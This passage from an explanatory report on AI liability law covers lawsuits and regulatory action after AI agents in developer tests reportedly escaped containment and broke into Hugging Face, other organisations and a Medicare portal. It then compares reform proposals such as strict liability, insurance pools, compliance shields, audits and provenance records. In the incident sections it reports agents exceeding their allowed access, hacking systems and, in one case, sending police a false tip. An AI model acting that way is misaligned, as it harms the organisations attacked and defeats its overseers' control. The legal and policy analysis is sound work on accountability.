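Someone other than the target sued OpenAI over the attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the case has no merit. Because the plaintiff was not the target, it may also have trouble showing that OpenAI's conduct harmed it, as American courts usually require. If courts dismiss such cases on that ground, they will not decide how carefully a developer must contain an agent during a test.

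### Federal and state action

Public authorities can act without waiting for a victim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies and followed it with demands in October. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, believes companies answer for their agents. His view is consistent with American agency law, but it does not settle which company should answer when a developer supplies the agent and an evaluator runs the test.

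A federal task force has also issued an instruction to report incidents. Reporting would address the kind of delay that left the Australian government uninformed. The aviation and nuclear cases suggest that reporting works best when the body that receives the reports can warn others and order repairs.

The states moved faster towards penalties. In August a coalition of attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, demanded more openness from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", but OpenAI says it was for internal use only. The difference matters legally because product liability, and most of the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers, begin when a company puts a product on the market. A model that escapes during testing may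 therefore fall outside them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which depends on a sale. Reuters describes the case as the first a state has brought over the cyberattacks.

The unfair competition claim covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. Like the criminal charge against Boeing, this part of the case is largely about what the company said.

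A public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. This comparison resembles Learned Hand's, except that a court would weigh a danger to the public instead of one victim's loss. The state also argues that others should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments.

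OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", which suggests they were more alike than the public evidence supports.

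California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas with published material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If this is true, OpenAI chose to explain one incident in detail while resisting questions about the others.

OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. Other developers had similar incidents, and a court order against one company would not change its competitors' tests. But a whole industry can be careless, as Hand held in the case about tugboats without radios. The Hugging Face attack also differs from the incidents at Irregular because OpenAI ran the test by itself.

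California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but OpenAI's technical report attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, messages that drew agents away from their goals, and very persistent models. Probably nobody could have predicted that exact sequence, but courts usually ask only whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that something in its test environment had taken over one of its own services.

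The penalties could be small, depending on how the court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and asks for an order requiring it to test its models safely.

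Such an order could matter more than the money, because OpenAI would answer to a judge for how it runs its tests. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

### Control, knowledge, loss and answers compared

| Incident | Who had control | Who knew | Who bore the loss | Who has answered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI staff saw warning signs, but Hugging Face found the intrusion | Hugging Face, and users whose accounts the agents exploited | OpenAI has published its findings and faces lawsuits |
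| Tests involving Irregular | Irregular over the test environment, developers over the models | Anthropic found its cases by searching its records, and two victims had noticed nothing | The organisations that the models broke into | The developers and Irregular have made public statements |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | The Australian government learned late | The government, and anyone whose data the agents saw | A parliamentary hearing has examined the incident |

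The companies have been quicker to explain themselves than Boeing or Airbus were. OpenAI published its technical report six weeks after the attack and wrote that the incident should never have happened. It also paused some of its training and says the delays have been costly. These consequences are real, but OpenAI imposed them on itself. The money it spent on its own security did not go to the organisations its agents attacked.

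## Which arrangements would keep control and accountability together?

Reformers have proposed five main ways to make the parties that control AI systems answer for them: strict liability, compulsory insurance, legal protection for developers that pass a safety review, independent oversight, and better records. Some of these proposals conflict. Legal protection for developers that pass a review, for example, would remove some of the liability that other reformers want to add.

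### Strict liability for developers

Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability for AI developers won support in autumn 2026 as AI companies disclosed more incidents. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil, a leading advocate, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

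Weil starts with the questions courts ask in a negligence case. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to be just as narrow about AI. They would ask whether the developer had done the usual training and testing, not whether it should have released a system that nobody knew how to make safe. A developer that followed best practice might owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails would probably fail. If it had to pay for the harm either way, it would have a reason to act on what its engineers knew, perhaps by delaying the release.

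In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) adds that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to settle that question before it can write safety rules, whereas the cost of liability depends on the harm that occurs. He also describes a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that he helped to design. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The developer would be liable if the victims showed that a human who did the same would have committed a civil wrong, and that neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. This is close to the argument from control, because users and intermediaries would not have to answer for conduct they could not have expected.

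Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this account underestimates negligence law, because courts can find that the decision to release something was careless. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. He also worries that strict liability would make developers hold back useful models. A model that finds software flaws may protect millions of people who never pay the developer, but under strict liability the developer would pay for every attack the model assisted.

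Strict liability has a discouraging record in the nuclear industry. TEPCO faced unlimited strict liability, yet its executives put off building defences against the tsunami that its own engineers had calculated. Perhaps they did not believe the calculation. But the company also could not have paid for the disaster alone, and neither could an AI developer whose model caused one on that scale.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

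Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The costs and the chances of disaster in this table are his, and the other columns follow from them if the developer cares only about money:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Developer's expected cost if courts require the advanced programme |
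|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million | $200 million |

The developer can lose no more than $5 billion, so moving from the basic to the advanced programme saves it only $25 million in expected liability. The move costs an extra $40 million, so under strict liability the developer stays with the basic programme. Under a negligence rule that requires the advanced programme, the developer avoids all liability by adopting it, which makes it the cheapest choice. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives developers better incentives when an accident could bankrupt them.

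That advantage is limited, because neither rule would lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme. That programme is the best for society, with a total cost of $400 million against $1.05 billion for the advanced one. But even if courts required it, the developer would still choose the basic programme, since an expected loss of $60 million is less than the $200 million it would otherwise spend.

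Weil proposes instead that courts charge developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer serious side effects. This shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable one might do far more damage. The court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. If a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages for each near miss should be about $5 billion, which a large developer might be able to pay. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each should be $500 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare, and that governments might then have to approve models before release.

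American courts might reject such awards anyway. The Supreme Court has suggested that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and a near miss may cause little harm to compensate.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures. The bill is more limited than Weil's proposal. It would treat a frontier model as a product and the developer as its manufacturer, but the claimant would still have to show that the model was defective.

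A court would decide that by considering how well the developer had tested and secured the model, how easily people could bypass its safeguards, and whether someone could have stopped it in time. A control that nobody could use under realistic conditions would not be enough to protect the developer. The Therac-25's "P" key was such a control, because it let operators stop or continue but the screen did not show them which was safe.

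The developer, the distributor and the operator could each be liable for the victim's whole loss if their conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of it. They would then divide the cost according to what each had contributed, including how much each knew about the model's behaviour and risks. Because developers and their customers could both be liable, a developer could not simply leave safety to its customers, as the upstream firm did under a weak rule in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

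The bill would also void any contract term that makes a customer cover the developer's liability under the bill. In the earlier example of a stolen access key, a security firm owed OpenAI the full €2 million that a hospital had won. If the hospital had won under this bill, OpenAI could have recovered from the firm only a share based on the firm's part in causing the harm.

Publishing a model's weights would not end the developer's responsibility. The Future of Life Institute lists a developer that releases weights as a manufacturer. The developer could escape liability by proving that someone else's substantial changes to the model caused the harm, but not if it knew or should have known that the release would make such changes possible. Since people routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models, this defence would rarely work.

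### Open models and the problem of tracing

Victims would still have to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that this is harder with an open-weight model, because a developer can keep logs only if it hosts the model. In the earlier example of the lock, hosting the model with the lock cost the developer 110,000, and publishing the weights led to 200,000 of expected harm. If victims could identify the model only half the time, publishing would cost the developer 100,000 in liability. Under strict liability for releases, publishing would then be cheaper for the developer than hosting, even though it is more dangerous. A negligence rule has the same weakness, but a developer that published the weights without a good reason would be more likely to lose in court.

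Kahn mentions the opposite danger, that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Which effect is larger depends on how often victims can trace an attack. He also suggests that strict liability might push AI companies to compete with their customers. A developer that has to pay for its customers' accidents may well prefer to sell the finished service itself.

### Letting a jury infer carelessness

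Ramakrishnan proposes a rule between ordinary negligence and strict liability. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to produce some evidence of carelessness before a judge will let a jury decide. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", clearly flawed behaviour by the model would be enough evidence. The jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

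Courts already reason like this about some accidents. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court could recognise a malfunction in an AI model by asking whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional wrong if a human had done it, whether it violated clear expectations of safety, or whether it contradicted what the developer intended.

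The Therac-25 accidents are a good argument for such a rule. AECL's engineers told one hospital that the fault was impossible and could not reproduce the fault at another, so a patient had little chance of explaining what had gone wrong. People who bring claims over AI systems may also have trouble finding an expert to explain a fault, because many people who understand frontier models work or used to work for the developers, or need their permission to study the models.

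A second change would address harms that negligence law mostly doesn't cover, such as purely financial loss. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a human did them. One of his examples is a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but leaves the company with the cost of investigating.

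This would help the haulage firm whose records the bank's agent deleted. A person who used a password found in a shared folder to enter a stranger's system and delete four thousand entries might well have committed a crime. The firm could reach a jury without seeing the filter's rules. But the developer could still blame the stray password rather than its own carelessness. The doctrine also works less well for an agent that merely shows poor judgement, because it is hard to say when a bad decision becomes a malfunction.

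Another advantage of negligence over product liability is that it covers accidents during a developer's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why liability can discourage investigation

Ramakrishnan warns that under all of these rules, a developer that investigates a risk collects evidence against itself, as Reed and colleagues observed of monitoring. That evidence may help claimants prove that the model caused their injury, or that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. The same is true of other dangerous products, but it matters more for AI because developers have most of the expertise needed to find the risks.

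Strict liability would not solve the problem, because it would make the developer's state of mind less important but evidence about what caused an injury even more damaging. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to look for and disclose a harmful incident, or that had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for failing to employ investigators, which might influence their decisions even if the company would go bankrupt anyway.

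He doubts such changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that building on tort law was better than detailed regulation. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt and empower independent parties to check.

### Compulsory insurance with a shared pool

An insurance scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act would make every frontier developer buy private insurance and contribute to a common pool after an accident too large for one insurer to cover. Victims would be paid even if the developer went bankrupt. Developers would also have a reason to monitor one another, as American electricity companies did after Three Mile Island.

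Weil writes that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a particular system was likely to cause in order to set the amount of cover. Insurers would need similar estimates to decide which systems to insure and how much to charge. He thinks both sets of estimates would require advances in the science of testing models.

Accident records will not supply these figures for a long time. Suppose an insurer wants to cover a possible loss of $10 billion. The expected cost is $10 million a year if the annual chance of that loss is 0.1%, and $100 million if it is 1%. Ten years without an accident would barely help the insurer tell which chance is right, because even at 1% there would be about a 90% chance of no accident in that time. The insurer would learn more from near misses, if developers reported them.

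An AI insurer also has to worry about many claims at once. A reactor accident usually affects one site, but a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Different developers may also share a weakness, as the four companies that relied on Irregular's tests did.

The pool would have few members, so each would owe a lot after a large accident. If an accident caused $10 billion in damage and private insurance covered $500 million, the owners of 95 American reactors would owe $100 million per reactor, while six AI developers would owe almost $1.6 billion each. The developers would also be paying for accidents they had no power to prevent, which would separate accountability from control in a new way. The scheme would reduce this problem if members could inspect one another's safety work and charge riskier members more.

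Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because it caps what the industry must pay. He argues that a cap makes sense if the goal is to compensate victims, but not if the goal is to make developers prevent catastrophes. He writes that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would ensure frontier AI is safe. A cap also leaves the public to bear the largest losses.

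Private insurers have moved both to exclude AI risks and to cover them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general business liability policies. A few specialists sell separate cover. In 2025, for example, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays for some losses when an AI system performs badly. Ordinary policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but reactor owners have a compulsory scheme that covers them. A business whose policy excludes AI may have no cover for AI-related harm unless it buys a separate policy.

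### *Riegel v. Medtronic* and compliance shields

A compliance shield reduces or removes the liability of a maker that met a safety standard or passed a review. American law has had a strong one for medical devices since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency surgery and later sued Medtronic, claiming the device's design and labelling were defective.

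The FDA had given the catheter full approval. A 1976 federal law bars states from setting safety requirements for a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that awarding damages under state law would impose such a requirement, so Riegel's claims failed. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules. The law also does not generally block claims over devices that the FDA only cleared as equivalent to an older product, which is how the Therac-25 reached the market.

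The best argument for shielding manufacturers from lawsuits is that an expert agency can weigh a device's benefits for all patients against its dangers, while a jury sees only the person who was hurt. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, did not believe that Congress had meant to take away patients' right to compensation when it passed a law to protect them. If the FDA approves a bad design by mistake, the manufacturer keeps control of the design without having to compensate the people it injures, and those people would also have great difficulty suing the agency.

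A liability shield could counteract the problem Ramakrishnan describes by giving AI developers a reason to let outsiders examine their models. But the Boeing case is a strong reason for caution. The FAA issued its certificate without understanding MCAS, and if that certificate had protected Boeing from lawsuits, the victims' families might have received nothing through the courts.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

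Successive versions of one California bill offered different levels of protection from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which private organisations designated by the state's attorney general could certify AI models. Certification would have given civil immunity for harm the model caused. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a later version with weaker protection. If the model was certified when the injury happened, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

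The governor signed the final version on 9 September 2026, and it contains neither the immunity nor the presumption. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. If the haulage firm sued a developer whose agent had passed an audit, immunity would have ended the case. The presumption would have counted the certificate against the firm from the start, which is almost the reverse of Ramakrishnan's doctrine. Under the law as passed, the developer can tell the jury about the audit, and the firm can reply that the auditors never tested for deletions.

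The law gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, and failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. Earlier drafts would have taken effect only if the legislature also passed AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors, but the final text drops that condition.

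The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers broader protection, covering many civil claims over mistakes their AI makes when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish details of how the model works, its limits and its instructions, and it would lose the protection if it was reckless. The doctor or lawyer would still answer to the patient or client, which is reasonable when a competent professional should notice the error. But if nobody could detect the error from the published details, the professional would be accountable for something only the developer could fix.

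### Independent oversight

Outsiders can examine a developer in several ways. An audit checks at one point in time whether a company meets a standard. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, with regular access to its staff and records. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer normally has to write it, and a reviewer looks for gaps.

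OpenAI's test in July suggests what a safety case and an embedded evaluator could add. A safety case would have had to claim, with evidence, that the agents could not reach the internet, but OpenAI staff had seen agents reach it in May. An embedded evaluator might have connected that observation with the security alert in June, but would also have needed the authority to stop the test, because on-call staff had already advised that it could continue.

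Testing organisations find it hard to stay independent of the companies they test. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the large AI companies founded many of the leading testing organisations and make up most of their staff. He thinks many of them probably still hold shares in those companies. The organisations also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. California's law addresses part of this problem, though a company can still choose which auditor to hire next year. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, verification organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result, and must be free from those companies' control.

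An evaluator who works inside a company can still miss a problem. The Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator came under pressure from managers. The American nuclear regulator had its own inspectors based at the Davis-Besse plant while acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared and checked the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years.

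### Who answers if the evaluator is wrong?

Courts have considered this question for medical devices. The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them around the world. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system without finding the fraud. PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued the certifier. The European Court of Justice held in 2017 that EU law did not automatically make such certifiers liable to patients, but that national law could. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent.

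Purely financial losses are harder to recover. Ramakrishnan cites *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York decision, as an example of judges' fear of open-ended liability. The decision protected careless accountants from most claims by outsiders who had relied on their audit. An AI auditor that missed the gap in the bank's filter could probably use similar reasoning against the haulage firm. California's new law lets the state remove an auditor's designation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or incompetence, but it does not create a right for victims to sue.

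If accountability follows control, an evaluator should answer for careless work within the task it accepted. The developer should remain accountable for the system, because only the developer can change it. An evaluator that runs the test itself, as Irregular did, or can veto a release has more control and should answer for more. But it should not have to pay for every accident it failed to predict, because nobody would take the job on those terms.

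The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not settle the question, because it is voluntary. Ramakrishnan makes an argument that could give such promises some legal force. He writes that many developers have already promised governments, including the US government, to guard against models that behave unlawfully, and that governments may have held back from regulation partly because of these promises. He thinks courts could therefore stop developers from denying that they have a duty of care. No court has to accept this argument, and it would work better for specific promises than vague ones.

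### Incident reports and logs

None of the other proposals works well if nobody can find out what happened. Kahn reports that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The agencies learned of this months after it happened, apparently because Anthropic had only just found it in its logs. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose any known incidents immediately and to help the organisations affected. Kahn calls the order the closest the administration had come to a mandate, since it had presented all its earlier measures as voluntary.

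A company that keeps poor records can escape an order to report known incidents. To prevent this, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would require developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of an AI model's behaviour for at least six years after the model's release. If a developer could not produce these records, the court could assume that they would have counted against it, so the developer could no longer plead ignorance by switching off its logs.

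Keeping logs for a long time is risky because they can contain customers' trade secrets and private conversations. Anthropic has already had to loosen a policy of keeping them for only 30 days. A legislature could limit the duty to records of what an agent did, such as the files it changed and the accounts it used, without requiring every conversation.

In the United States, aviation rules reduce the legal risk of investigating accidents and reporting mistakes. Nobody can use the official accident board's report as evidence in a claim for damages, although victims can still use the underlying facts. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can also avoid a penalty. Similar rules for AI could encourage developers to investigate accidents without exempting them from paying victims.

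### The responsibility tensor

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating each party's share of responsibility. It defines provenance as a continuous record of what each component of a system did, who supplied it, and what that party could have known.

Their method first measures how much each party contributed to the harm. A party's contribution is the actual probability of the harm minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions had been neutralised and everything else had stayed the same. A party counts only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The shares of all the parties, plus a remainder for institutions such as regulators and standards bodies, must add up to 1.

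In the bank's case, suppose investigators replay the night many times and the agent deletes the records in 80% of the runs. With a better filter, it deletes them in 10%, so the developer's contribution is 0.7. Without the stray password, it never deletes them, so the bank's contribution is 0.8. A wider test by the evaluator would have reduced the figure to 70%, a contribution of 0.1, but nobody had asked for one, and if the evaluator could not have foreseen the harm, its share is zero. The formula sets the ratio between the bank's and the developer's shares at 8 to 7, but it does not set the institutional remainder. If somebody sets that at 0.10, the bank's share is 0.48 and the developer's is 0.42.

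The responsibility tensor is a table with an extra dimension. It records a share for each party, each harm and each kind of responsibility, such as following standards or working carefully in practice. Somebody must also decide how much each kind matters:

| Party | Standards | Practice | Share if both count equally | Share if standards count for three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
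| Developer | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Institutions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The numbers are invented, but they reveal a difficulty. Changing the weights makes the developer more responsible than the bank, although nothing about the accident has changed. The new shares also no longer match the 8 to 7 ratio, so the two parts of the method can conflict. In reply to a similar objection, Hu and colleagues say that disagreement over the weights is useful because it brings value judgements into the open. They want the parties to agree on the weights before the system is used. A bank with little bargaining power might then have to accept weights that favour the developer.

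The experiments by Hu and colleagues support a more modest claim, that monitors trained to read the record of an agent's actions so far can predict whether it will fail. On four sets of test tasks, the monitors did much better than chance. In one set, which involved using websites, a badly chosen search query was a warning sign that typically appeared a quarter of the way through a run, and about half of the runs with this sign failed. Such warnings could help an operator stop an agent early. But the monitors didn't identify who was at fault. The researchers themselves attributed bad queries to the company that had built the search tool.

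The objection that such records are expensive and favour large companies has some force. Hu and colleagues answer that lack of trust holds back the use of agents, so better records would speed it up. The record would be valuable even without the calculation. A replay showing that a better filter would have prevented most of the deletions would greatly help a court divide the haulage firm's loss, and the court could do the weighing itself, much as Learned Hand did with the ropes and the missing attendant.

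### Which separations each proposal would close

| Proposal | Separation it would close | Separation it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers | A careful developer controls a dangerous model but owes nothing for the harm | Harm larger than the developer's assets, and attacks that nobody can trace to a model |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | A developer passes its liability to customers by contract, or avoids it by publishing the weights | Harm without a provable defect, and possibly accidents during internal tests |
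| Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine | A developer escapes because only it has the evidence of its carelessness | Unclear malfunctions, untraceable attacks and harm beyond the developer's assets |
| Compulsory insurance and a pool | A bankrupt developer leaves its victims unpaid | Losses above the cap, and members that pay for accidents they could not prevent |
| Compliance shield | None directly, though it may encourage developers to accept outside review | A developer controls a certified design but does not answer for its faults |
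| Independent oversight | Outsiders who must judge a system lack information about it | Evaluators without the power to stop a system, and victims without a claim if a review is wrong |
| Incident reports, logs and provenance | A party escapes because nobody can reconstruct what it did or knew | Who must pay, and who decides how much each kind of responsibility counts |
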